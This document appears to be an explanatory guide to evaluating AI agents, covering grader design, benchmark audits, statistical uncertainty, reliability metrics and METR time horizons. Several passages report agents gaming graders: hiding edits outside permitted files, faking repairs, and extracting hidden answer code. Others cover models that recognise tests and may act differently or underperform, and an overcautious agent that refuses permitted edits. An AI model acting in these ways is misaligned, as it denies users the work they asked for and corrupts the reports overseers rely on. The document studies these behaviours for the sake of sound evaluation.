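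After each run, the company discards the container and starts the next run from a fresh copy. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the project history left by earlier trials. Leftover files can also lower scores by filling the disk. Several runs may then fail for the same reason, and those failures are weak evidence about the agent's ability.

Finally, the company needs a *reference solution*, which is finished work that passes every check. It shows that an agent can replace the library without touching the protected folder. If that were impossible, the agent would have to choose between doing the job and obeying the rule, and the task would test that choice instead. A reference solution also helps explain a score of zero. Anthropic says that when a frontier model fails 100 out of 100 attempts at a task, the task is usually broken.

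### Grading the final state and grading the path

Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Work Agents*, give a general formula for a grader. Slightly simplified, it is

S = V(T, E₀, τ, E, O)

The grader V gives the verdict S. T is the task with its requirements, E₀ is the starting state of the environment, τ is the record of actions and tool results, E is the environment's state at the time of grading, and O is what the agent delivered, such as an answer or a document. *Outcome grading* uses E and O, often comparing E with E₀ to see what has changed. *Path grading* uses τ.

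Outcome grading is usually better for deciding whether an agent finished a job. In AndroidWorld, a benchmark of tasks on a phone, a message counts as sent only if it appears in the phone's database, whatever steps the agent took.

A grader that checks only the final state can pass an agent that hasn't done the task. In *Incident-Arena* (2026), a benchmark of repairs to computer systems, some agents deliberately restored a service temporarily instead of fixing the fault. Suppose a server crashes every few hours because a program gradually uses up its memory. The server works normally for a while after a restart, so a grader that checks it immediately would accept the restart as a repair. The evaluator could run the server for a day before grading it, or check the transcript for a change to the faulty program.

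Grading an agent's steps fails when the grader accepts only one way of working. In one of Anthropic's example tasks, the agent must fix a login page that accepts an empty password. One grader requires the agent to use the tools for reading files, editing files and running tests, so an agent that made the same repair from the command line would fail that check. Anthropic considers it too rigid to require a fixed sequence of tool calls, because agents regularly find valid methods that the designers didn't expect.

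A path grader can also accept wrong work. CVE-Bench asks agents to attack web applications. In one kind of attack, the agent tells the database to pause if a guess about its contents is correct, and measures the delay. The grader searched the database's log for the pause command, so an agent could pass by putting the command anywhere in a query, even if the database never executed it. According to Zhu and colleagues, this raised measured performance by 32.5%.

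The protection rule limits what the agent may do while pursuing its goal, so the company has to grade the steps it takes. This is easier than grading whether the agent followed a prescribed method, because the grader only has to detect a forbidden change and the agent can do the rest of the job in any order.

### A checklist and the errors it found

Zhu and colleagues turned such cases into the *Agentic Benchmark Checklist*. It rests on two equivalences:

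agent has the ability ⇔ agent completes the task ⇔ grader reports success

*Task validity* fails when an agent can complete the task without the ability being tested, or can't complete it despite having that ability. *Outcome validity* fails when the grader accepts incorrect work or rejects correct work.

The checklist items for task validity cover whether evaluators fixed the software versions, cleared old data between runs, kept the answers away from the agent and wrote a program that solves the task. The checklist also recommends looking at odd results in pilot runs, such as agents that fail easy tasks but pass difficult ones. The items for outcome validity depend on the grader. A grader that searches for a phrase has to handle the word "not" and reject an answer that lists every possibility. A grader that compares states should check what should stay the same as well as what should change.

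The researchers applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had problems with task validity, seven had problems with outcome validity, and none met all the criteria for reporting results. They ran experiments to measure the effects of some faults:

| Benchmark | Fault | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | An agent that does nothing passes the impossible tasks | Such an agent scores 38% |
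| SWE-Lancer | The agent can replace the tests | It can score 100% without solving a task |
| KernelBench (programs for graphics chips) | Test inputs vary in value but not in shape or memory layout | Correctness about 31 points too high |
| WebArena (website tasks) | The grader ignores irrelevant extra text, and its model judge accepts some empty answers | Scores 1.4–5.2% too high |
| OSWorld, Chrome tasks | Websites changed after release | Score 28 points too low for one agent |

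Some τ-bench tasks contain requests that an agent should refuse, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The grader counts a refusal as correct if the database stays the same, so an agent that returns an empty reply also passes. As a result, the empty-reply agent beat an agent running on GPT-4o, which scored 35%.

The 38% and the 100% are scores an agent could get by doing nothing or cheating. They don't show that honest agents' scores were too high by that much, because an agent that reads the airline's policy and refuses the change passes legitimately. The KernelBench figure is better evidence of inflated scores, since the researchers re-examined programs that an AI system had written. The OSWorld figure equals the share of broken tasks, 13 out of 46, so the agent would gain 28 points only if it solved all 13 after they were repaired.

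Zhu and colleagues also gave each benchmark one point for every item it satisfied. The average is useful for comparing how careful benchmark makers were, but it isn't enough to judge whether a particular benchmark can be trusted, because one failed item can invalidate the results. For example, SWE-Lancer failed to isolate its tests, which is enough to make an agent's perfect score on it meaningless.

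Graders that reject correct work can have equally large effects. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, where agents reproduce the results of scientific papers. An Anthropic researcher then found that the grader rejected "96.12" when it expected "96.124991…", that some instructions were ambiguous, and that some results were partly random, so they couldn't be reproduced exactly. After repairs, the model scored 95%. The second run also used a less restrictive harness, so the repairs may not explain the whole increase.

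### The SWE-bench audits

SWE-bench shows how hard it is to find faults in a grader, even when experts look for them. Each task gives a model a description of a real software problem and the project's code from before the problem was fixed. The grader runs tests that the project's developers wrote for their own fix, so a different fix can fail even if it is just as good. To remove unfair tasks, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them in 2024 and published 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

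OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a new audit of 138 of those 500 tasks. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4%. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one set of tests failed unless the solution contained a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for functionality that the description didn't mention. One task's tests covered three bugs, though its description covered only one. A further 5.1% had other faults.

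OpenAI chose the 138 tasks because its o3 model hadn't solved them consistently in 64 attempts, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 tasks, about 16% of the 500. Auditing failures is a poor way to find tests that accept wrong solutions, because those solutions are counted as successes. Earlier research that Zhu and colleagues cite found that agents had passed 5.2% of the Verified tasks without a correct solution.

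A model can also pass an unfair test from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called "edit_only", which the task description didn't clearly ask for. The model's reasoning included the fact that the project had added this parameter around version 4.1. A more competent programmer who had never seen the project's later versions would probably have failed.

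OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation later in 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 of them. AI agents investigated the flagged tasks under a researcher's supervision and found 200 broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five software engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and they found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Neither the agents nor the engineers reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter hadn't flagged, so their counts exclude any broken tasks it missed.

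A model can pass some broken tasks. The best model passed 80.3% of the tasks, about 587. Only 531 remain without the 200 broken ones, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken tasks. By the first review's count, only about 30 had tests that were too lenient. On the others it passed, the model may have guessed what the tests required, worked it out from the surrounding code or remembered the solution.

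*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a blog post, reports an independent audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks that found many lenient tests. In one task, users should be able to register without an email address, but both tests supply one. Tests for another task wrongly expect the operator "is not one of" to give "false" for a number that isn't in the list. A random sample is better than OpenAI's filter for estimating how common a fault is across the benchmark. However, the author relied heavily on Claude's reading of the tests, whereas OpenAI had several engineers check each flagged task.

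OpenAI now hopes experienced developers will write benchmarks specifically to test models. Tests written for a real bug fix only had to satisfy the people working on that project, who could also discuss anything the bug description left out.

### Agents that exploit the grader

When a job is too hard or tedious, an agent may look for another way to get the score, which is called *reward hacking*. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering jobs, checked for it in 2,912 trials by fourteen models. In 38 trials (1.3%), the agent's commands showed it pursuing the score without doing the intended work. One agent edited the program that collected its changes, to hide edits outside the permitted files. Another wrote special shortcuts for functions shown in the public part of the task, but these shortcuts failed the hidden checks.

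Tampering with the grader never raised a score, because the grader used its own clean copy of the project and the checking programs. Eight other attempts earned some credit. The researchers set those scores to zero, which lowered no model's average by more than 0.13 points. This is encouraging evidence for the design, but attempts could succeed much more often on a benchmark with an exposed grader. The rate of attempts also depends on the model, and reached 5.3% for Argon, which ranked in the middle.

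Two benchmarks could report very different rates of reward hacking for the same agent if one counted attempts and the other counted successful exploits. In *Incident-Arena*, a model judge gave each run a suspicion score from 0 to 1. A score of 0.3 counted as an attempt, which included just looking for solution files, and 0.85 counted as an exploit. An exploit was successful only if the agent also got the reward. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) calls current methods of measuring reward hacking underdeveloped because they often rely on model judges reading the transcripts afterwards.

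Evaluators shouldn't depend on catching every exploit. They can keep the grader on a separate machine, use inputs that the agent hasn't seen, and attack the grader themselves before the first run. Even then, they should check the transcripts. In an earlier version of *Incident-Arena*, an agent used a flaw in the environment to run its own commands on the grader's machine.

### Agents that recognise a test

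*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) distinguishes exploiting the mechanics of a test from *evaluation awareness*. An agent can exploit a weak grader it finds while exploring its files without considering whether it is being tested. Another may recognise the test and behave better than it would in real use, but leave the grader alone.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) defines evaluation awareness as the ability to distinguish a test from real use. This is separate from a model's propensity to think about the distinction without being asked and to act on it. A model that recognises a test might follow rules more carefully, break them because the consequences aren't real, or deliberately do badly. Its score would then overstate or understate how well it does in real use.

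Developers have reported large increases in how often models mention that they may be in a test. According to Li and colleagues, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of some test runs. Anthropic reported that the rate for the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training. These rates come from different tests, so the rise during Sonnet 4.5's training is more informative than the comparison between the two models.

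Li and colleagues measured how well 12 models could tell evaluations from real use. They gave the models 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked up to five questions about each, such as whether someone needed the answer or was only measuring the model. The AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing, ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model tested had the highest AUC of that company's models.

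If a model answers honestly, asking it directly probably shows the limit of its ability to recognise a test, since a model that can't do so when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. The collection of transcripts also influenced the result. Every judge model, whichever company had made it, rated transcripts written by Claude models as more like real use than those written by GPT or Gemini models. The writer's identity explained about 11% of the variation in ratings of real conversations, so the judges were partly responding to style.

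Counting how often a model mentions being tested can miss a lot of evaluation awareness. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examines the internal computations of six models. In every model, a pattern in these computations distinguished test questions from real users' messages with an AUC above 0.7. The researchers then gave each model 1,000 questions from a test of honesty, three times each. A model judge found no sign of evaluation awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's outputs.

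The internal pattern may reflect subject and wording as well as awareness of being tested, because questions from an honesty test differ from ordinary messages in both. It also barely predicted which questions would lead a model to mention a test. But when Heidari and colleagues artificially strengthened the test-like side of the pattern, models mentioned evaluation more often, which suggests some link between the pattern and these mentions.

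Heidari and colleagues describe an outside organisation that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often. In the folder example, the company can make the test harder to recognise by using its own past jobs, with their real file names and untidy messages. It can then check whether another model can tell real transcripts from test transcripts in a mix of both. If it can, the company should find out which details reveal the test before trusting a low rate of violations.

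### The folder grader and its paired task

On the computer that hosts the container, the company logs every time a program creates, writes, renames or deletes a file in the protected folder. After each write, it also stores a *hash*, a short code calculated from the file's contents that almost certainly changes if the contents do. The agent has no access to this log. The log records edits that the agent later undoes, which a before-and-after comparison misses. Comparing the folder after every tool call could miss them too, because a single command can change a file, run the tests and change it back.

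A log of writes alone would be too strict. A formatting program may save a file again without altering anything, and the hash shows that this isn't an edit. A second grader runs the project's tests and checks whether the agent replaced the library and tidied up the other folders. Before testing any agent, the company tries both graders on scripted runs with known answers:

| Scripted run | Job | Protection rule |
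|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | Done | Followed |
| Does nothing | Not done | Followed |
| Formats the whole project, changing protected files | Done | Broken |
| Edits a protected file, then restores it | Done | Broken |
| Copies the folder elsewhere and edits the copy | Done | Followed |
| Saves a protected file again with the same contents | Done | Followed |

The second row has the same problem as τ-bench. An agent that does nothing never breaks the rule, so the company has to report the two verdicts together.

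An agent might also finish the job and leave the folder alone only because it avoids any folder that someone has mentioned. To detect this, the company builds a second version of the task with the same files and the same late request to tidy up the formatting, but the first message says that the agent *may* edit the folder. The reference solution formats the folder too, and the grader requires the agent to do the same. Anthropic used similar pairs when it tested web search in Claude, with some questions that needed a search and others that the model should answer from memory. The second kind was needed to catch an agent that searched for everything.

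Suppose two agents do 100 runs of each version:

| | Editing forbidden: folder unchanged | Editing allowed: folder formatted |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 92 | 95 |
| Agent B | 99 | 30 |

Agent B scores higher on the first version, but on the second it usually leaves the folder alone even when the user wants it formatted. Much of its 99% may therefore be due to general caution. Agent A's behavior depends much more on the instruction, but it breaks the rule in 8 runs out of 100. A company whose folder contains irreplaceable files might reasonably choose B and format the folder by hand.

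## Making a score robust

Agent A left the folder alone in 92 of 100 runs. If the company repeated the test next month, it would probably get a different number. The model draws its tokens at random, and the company may choose other jobs or word the protection rule differently. A tool may fail during some runs, and the developer may have updated the model by then.

The company can average out the effects of random draws and of its choice of jobs by adding runs and jobs, and then report the remaining uncertainty. It can also average over wordings if it tests the kinds its users would write. Tool failures and model updates can shift the score, and more runs would only measure the shifted score more precisely, so the company should report results under those conditions separately.

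### Variation between identical runs

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran three open-weight models in two harnesses on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They tested each combination ten times at each of two temperatures, 60,000 runs in total. Depending on the combination, the best of the ten scores was 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points above the worst. An improvement of 2 or 3 points, measured by running each task once, may therefore be noise.

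Setting the temperature to zero didn't remove the variation, because rounding and the way servers group requests can change which token is most probable. At temperature zero, Qwen3-32B scored from 19.8% to 25.2% in one harness. Two runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens, and the agent then tried a different solution.

Lowering the temperature can also change how well the agent performs. In one harness, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the tasks at a temperature of 1.0 and 20.4% at zero. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, also advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise because it can make scores vary more between questions. Suppose a model answers one true-or-false question correctly 60% of the time and another 40% of the time. At temperature zero, it always gets the first right and the second wrong. Its answers no longer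 vary between runs, but the gap in accuracy between the two questions has grown from 20 percentage points to 100, and repeating the questions can't reduce it.

### The standard error

Miller treats the tasks in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger, imaginary collection of similar tasks. The *standard error* estimates how far the score on the sample typically lies from the score on the whole collection. For n independent tasks, of which the agent passes a share p,

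SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

An agent that passes 45 of 50 tasks has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 50) = 0.042, or 4.2 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, from about 82% to 98%. Halving the standard error would take four times as many tasks.

The formula is unreliable for scores near 0% or 100%. If the agent passes all 50 tasks, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that the score has no uncertainty. By a common rule of thumb, an evaluator who sees no failures in n tasks can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below 3/n, which is 6% here.

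It also assumes that the tasks are unrelated. MGSM, a mathematics test, contains 250 problems in ten languages each, and a model that solves a problem in French can probably solve it in German too. Miller corrects for this by adding a term for related tasks:

SE_clustered = √(SE² + (1/n²) · Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄))

Here s_i is the score on task i and s̄ is the average score. The sum covers every ordered pair of different tasks from the same group. If the agent tends to pass or fail a whole group together, most of these products are positive and the standard error grows. In Miller's calculations for Anthropic models, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points on MGSM and from 0.44 to 1.34 on DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages.

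Suppose the 50 tasks come from ten software projects, five from each, and the agent passes every task from nine projects and fails every task from the tenth. The score is still 90%, but the corrected standard error is 9.5 points, the same as for ten independent tasks.

Repeated runs of the same task are related, so five runs of each of 50 tasks don't count as 250 independent results. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a comparison on five tasks where one agent configuration led another by an average of 0.054, entirely because of a 0.300 lead on one task. The author then ran every task three times with each configuration and averaged the results, which made the scores more accurate but still left only five tasks to compare.

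To compare two agents on the same tasks, Miller recommends subtracting their scores task by task. The standard error of the difference is

SE_diff = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 · r · SE_A · SE_B)

where r is the correlation between the two agents' scores across tasks. If both have a standard error of 4.2 points and r is 0.5, SE_diff is also 4.2, compared with 5.9 if one ignores the correlation. Small differences still require many tasks. In one of Miller's examples, an evaluator needs about 969 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 3 points, even though the example assumes no variation between runs.

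Running only part of a benchmark saves money, but the part has to be large enough to compare agents. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) replayed published results to find how many tasks were needed, counting any lead as a win. For AppWorld, 15% of the tasks was enough. SWE-bench Verified required 90%, and on SWE-bench Lite even 95% left too many comparisons undecided.

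### One success in k runs, or k successes

An average success rate doesn't show whether an agent fails occasionally on every task or often on a few. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, used two metrics that do depend on this. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k runs of a task succeeds, and *pass^k* is the chance that all k succeed. If c of n runs succeeded, the estimates for that task are

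pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. For example, ten runs of a task form 45 pairs. If eight of the runs succeeded, 28 pairs contain two successes and one pair contains two failures. Pass^2 is therefore 28/45, or 62%, and pass@2 is 44/45, or 98%. The benchmark's score is the average over its tasks.

If an agent succeeds 90% of the time on every task, the probability that all eight runs of a task succeed (pass^8) is 0.9⁸, or 43%. A second agent that always succeeds on half the tasks and succeeds 80% of the time on the rest also averages 90%, but its pass^8 is (1 + 0.8⁸) / 2, or 58%. The probability that at least one of the eight runs succeeds (pass@8) is almost 100% for both agents.

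In Yao and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of its runs on customer-service tasks for a shop, but its pass^8, the chance of succeeding in all eight runs of a task, was below 25%. GPT-4o must have been quite reliable on some tasks and poor on others, because a 61% success rate on every task would have given a pass^8 of only 2%.

Recent models show large gaps too. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran agents 20 times on each of 507 business tasks:

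| Model | Pass@20 | Pass^20 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 93.9% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89.4% | 10.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.8% | 22.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 11.8% |

Claude Opus 5 had the highest pass^20, at 47.5%. GPT-6 Astra was second at 46.9%, although it ranked fifth by average success. These figures are somewhat high because the benchmark raises each task's success rate to the 20th power, so a task with 19 successes in 20 runs still counts as 0.95²⁰, or 36% of a success. GPT-5.2 succeeded in all 20 runs on only 44 tasks, or 8.7% of the total.

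Pass@k is the right metric when someone can check several attempts and keep one that works, as a programmer with good tests can. It also suits a security team that wants to know whether an attacker with k tries could make an agent reveal a password. Pass^k is better when an agent handles the same request many times and every answer matters, as with refunds at an airline. If only the total number of failures matters, the average success rate is enough.

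The choice of metric can change which model looks better. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a programming benchmark with five runs per task, Claude Opus 5.5 fully solved 47 tasks at least once, compared with 36 for GPT-6 Astra, but Astra solved more tasks in all five runs (15 versus nine). Opus 5.5 earned full credit in 26.6% of its runs and Astra in 23.4%, so Opus 5.5 was slightly more likely to succeed on a single attempt at an unfamiliar task. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* nevertheless suggests Astra for users who need a single attempt to be right. Astra's consistency is more useful to someone who already knows which tasks it can do.

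Pass^k also describes repeats of one task, but a company may give its agent a different job every night. If the jobs are selected at random, either of the two hypothetical agents above has a 90% chance of succeeding at each job and a 43% chance of succeeding at all of eight different jobs. In the folder example, agent A's 92% would give it only an 8% chance of getting through 30 such jobs without breaking the rule, while agent B's 99% would give it a 74% chance.

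### Studies of agent reliability

A benchmark score can be stable even if the agent isn't, because good and bad runs on different tasks cancel out. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Claude Fable 5.1 varied more between runs of the same task than any other model, but its overall score changed the least.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured reliability separately from accuracy, as engineers do for aircraft and nuclear reactors. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The tasks were 165 GAIA problems, which require searching the web and working with files, and 26 τ-bench airline tasks that earlier researchers had checked for errors. Each agent did every task five times.

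*Consistency* covers whether the runs of a task have the same outcome, use similar actions and cost about the same. For outcomes, the formula is the average over tasks of

(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of successful runs. A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, and 0.04 if three succeed.

*Robustness* is accuracy under changed conditions divided by ordinary accuracy, capped at 1. The researchers reworded each instruction in five ways. Separately, they made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed details such as date formats and data field names.

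*Predictability* measures how well the agent judges its own work. After each task, the agent rated its confidence *c* from 0 to 100%, and the researchers calculated 1 minus the average of (c − y)², where y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. An agent that is 90% confident and fails scores 0.19 for that task. The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. The researchers reported safety separately because an average could hide a rare but catastrophic action.

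Accuracy rose substantially over the 24 months, but overall reliability rose only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and very small ones on GAIA. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order. Most coped well with failing tools and changed formats, but some lost a lot of accuracy when the researchers only reworded the instructions. Newer models' confidence was closer to their success rate, but on GAIA it was no better a guide than before to which of their answers were wrong.

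The consistency formula may explain part of the slow progress in reliability. An agent that never solves a task scores 1, while a better one that solves it half the time scores close to 0, though few users would prefer the first. Pass^k avoids this problem because it gives consistent failure a score of 0. The scales for reliability and accuracy also have no common unit, so it is hard to say that reliability rose more slowly. The 26 airline tasks are a small sample, and the researchers used only one harness for each benchmark.

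Their case for measuring reliability doesn't depend on the trend. If two agents are equally accurate, the one that always fails on the same tasks is easier to manage, because its users can learn to avoid those tasks. In a post about an earlier version of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, in *New Paper*, acknowledge that progress slower than accuracy may still be fast. A straight-line projection would bring reliability to 100% within three years. They doubt that it will continue in a straight line, because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. (The post's range of 30% to 75% for outcome consistency predates a correction to the calculation.)

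How well agents cope with faults seems to depend on which faults they meet. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) tested 16 models on tasks in a clean environment and on versions with hazards added. The five models that did best in the clean environment fell from 92.9% there to 46.3% with hazards. Every model that had four attempts lost more from tasks it could no longer solve at all than from tasks it now solved only sometimes, so retrying would recover less than half of the loss. GPT-6 Astra moved from fifth place to first with hazards, so a ranking from the clean environment would have misled a buyer whose systems often fail.

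### More tasks or more runs

Miller divides the uncertainty in an average score into two parts:

SE² = (V_task + V_run / K) / n

V_task is the variance of the agent's true success rates across tasks, V_run is the average variance between runs of the same task, and K is the number of runs per task. Extra runs reduce only the part of SE² that comes from V_run. If the true success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, V_task is 1/12 and V_run is 1/6. Two runs per task instead of one then reduce SE² by a third, four reduce it by half, and no number of runs can reduce it by more than two thirds.

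If new tasks were free, the most precise plan would be to run as many tasks as possible once each. But someone has to write and check them. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) derives the best number of runs per task:

K = √((V_run / V_task) × (cost of a task / cost of a run))

On the programming benchmark in that study, V_run was 0.28 times V_task. Repeating runs became worthwhile once a new problem cost more than about 3.5 times as much as a run, and five runs per problem were optimal only if a new problem cost about 88 times as much as a run.

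The ratio depends on the agent and the tasks. It was also 0.28 for a Claude Sonnet agent in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026). In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), differences between runs made up about 54% of the variance, which implies a ratio of nearly 1.2. Evaluators therefore need a pilot test with at least two runs per task, because one run per task can't separate differences between runs from the rest of the variance.

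Repeats also show which tasks an agent can do reliably. The Sonnet agent solved 24 tasks at least once but only 12 of them every time. Most of the variation came from about a quarter of the tasks, and results on a typical task barely changed. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) starts with a few runs of every task and then adds runs for the tasks whose results vary most.

### A sampling plan for the folder

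The company did its 100 runs on one task, so the standard error of 2.7 points doesn't show how agent A would behave on other jobs. The company therefore turns some of its past jobs into tasks.

Suppose a pilot test gives a V_task of 0.018 and a V_run of 0.055, and that preparing a task costs as much as 12 runs (all invented figures). The best number of runs is √(3.06 × 12), or about six. With a budget worth 900 runs, the company could choose between these plans:

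| Tasks | Runs per task | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 888 | 13.4 points |
| 28 | 20 | 2.7 points |
| 50 | 6 | 2.3 points |
| 69 | 1 | 3.3 points |

It chooses 50 tasks with six runs each. It takes them from 50 different projects if it can, because tasks from the same project are probably related.

For each task, the company words the protection rule three ways and runs each wording twice. If employees will write the rule themselves, the average over all three wordings is the right score. If the harness will always insert the same sentence, the company should use that sentence for the main score and report the others separately. It also needs extra runs in which tools crash or time out, and another set in which the agent is allowed to edit the folder.

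El Filali and Bedar recommend testing for regressions whenever a system changes, so the company keeps the 50 tasks and runs them again after each model update. Suppose the share of runs with an unchanged folder falls from 92% to 88%. If both scores have a standard error of 2.3 points and their correlation across tasks is 0.6, the standard error of the difference is 2.1 points. The 4-point drop is 1.9 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold of 1.96. The company can't be confident that the update made the agent worse, but it could keep using the old version while it does more runs.

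## Giving a score a unit that can be read

More runs made the company's 92% more precise, but that score still describes only the 50 jobs the company tested. A percentage correct depends on the mix of tasks as much as on the agent. Suppose an agent passes 95% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones. It scores 80% on a benchmark with 80 easy tasks and 20 hard ones, but 35% on one with 20 easy and 80 hard.

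The percentage doesn't help much in predicting success on a single task either. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, which scored 79.8% on AIME, a US mathematics competition. We can't estimate the model's chance of solving a particular AIME problem from that figure alone, even if we know the problem is very easy or very hard. We would also need to know how its success rate changes with difficulty, which requires a scale of difficulty.

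### Time horizons

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) proposed measuring a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do its tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that the current set has 228 tasks, typically with about four human attempts each. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so if two people succeed, one in one hour and the other in four, the length is two hours.

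METR then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a logistic curve to the results:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · log₂(t)

Here p is the predicted probability of success on a task of length t. A more capable agent has a higher α, and β is the amount by which the log odds of success fall each time the length doubles. The *50% time horizon* is the length at which p is one half. The left side of the equation is then zero, so

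t₅₀ = 2^(α/β)

On an older version of METR's task set, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. The first is 10.7 times the second, or 3.42 doublings. The log odds are ln 4 = 1.39 at 80% and zero at 50%, so β is 1.39 / 3.42, or about 0.41. The odds of success therefore fall by only a third each time the task length doubles. The curve predicts 60% success at half the 50% horizon and 40% at twice the horizon.

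Because the curve is so shallow, an agent's horizon shrinks quickly when a user needs higher reliability. Extending the same curve gives about 7 minutes for 90% and 7 seconds for 99%. The tasks are far from sufficient to support the 99% figure. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could change the result a lot.

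A five-hour horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent can work on its own. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The agent's chance of success also varies among five-hour tasks and isn't 50% on each one. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

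The people METR times are also new to each project. METR recommends thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelance contractor could finish in two hours. An employee who already knows the project might need much less time.

### Long tasks and estimated times

Time horizons have become less precise as agents have improved, because METR had few very long tasks. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR also lacked a usable measurement of how long humans took on 29% of the tasks, and relied on an expert's estimate instead. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, says in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that this happens more often with long tasks. Cotra gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May 2026, METR warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable.

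*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) calculates how much errors in the human times affect METR's time horizons. Accounting for uncertainty in the human times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. METR's method also ignores failed human attempts, and accounting for them raised the horizons by 28–47%.

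The doubling time, which is how long the best agents' horizon takes to double, changed by less than 10% in every variation. This is to be expected if the errors affect all tasks alike, because doubling every human time doubles every horizon without changing the growth rate. The errors would matter more if METR had recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether it had.

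When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended mostly on how METR scored cheating. It counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. Sol did this more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. On one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

| How METR scored the cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
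|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

If Sol had attempted those tasks honestly, it would presumably have solved some and failed others. Scoring every cheating run as a failure therefore gives a rough lower limit for its ability, and scoring them all as successes gives a rough upper limit, provided that METR caught all the cheating. Leaving the runs out removed all the data on several of the long tasks that METR needed most.

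METR didn't consider any of the three values robust. It concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. A user who needs honest work may still prefer the 11.3-hour value, because it counts cheating runs as failures, as that user would.

In November 2026, METR published a new evaluation, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the evaluation adds much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that time horizons double every 3.6 months.

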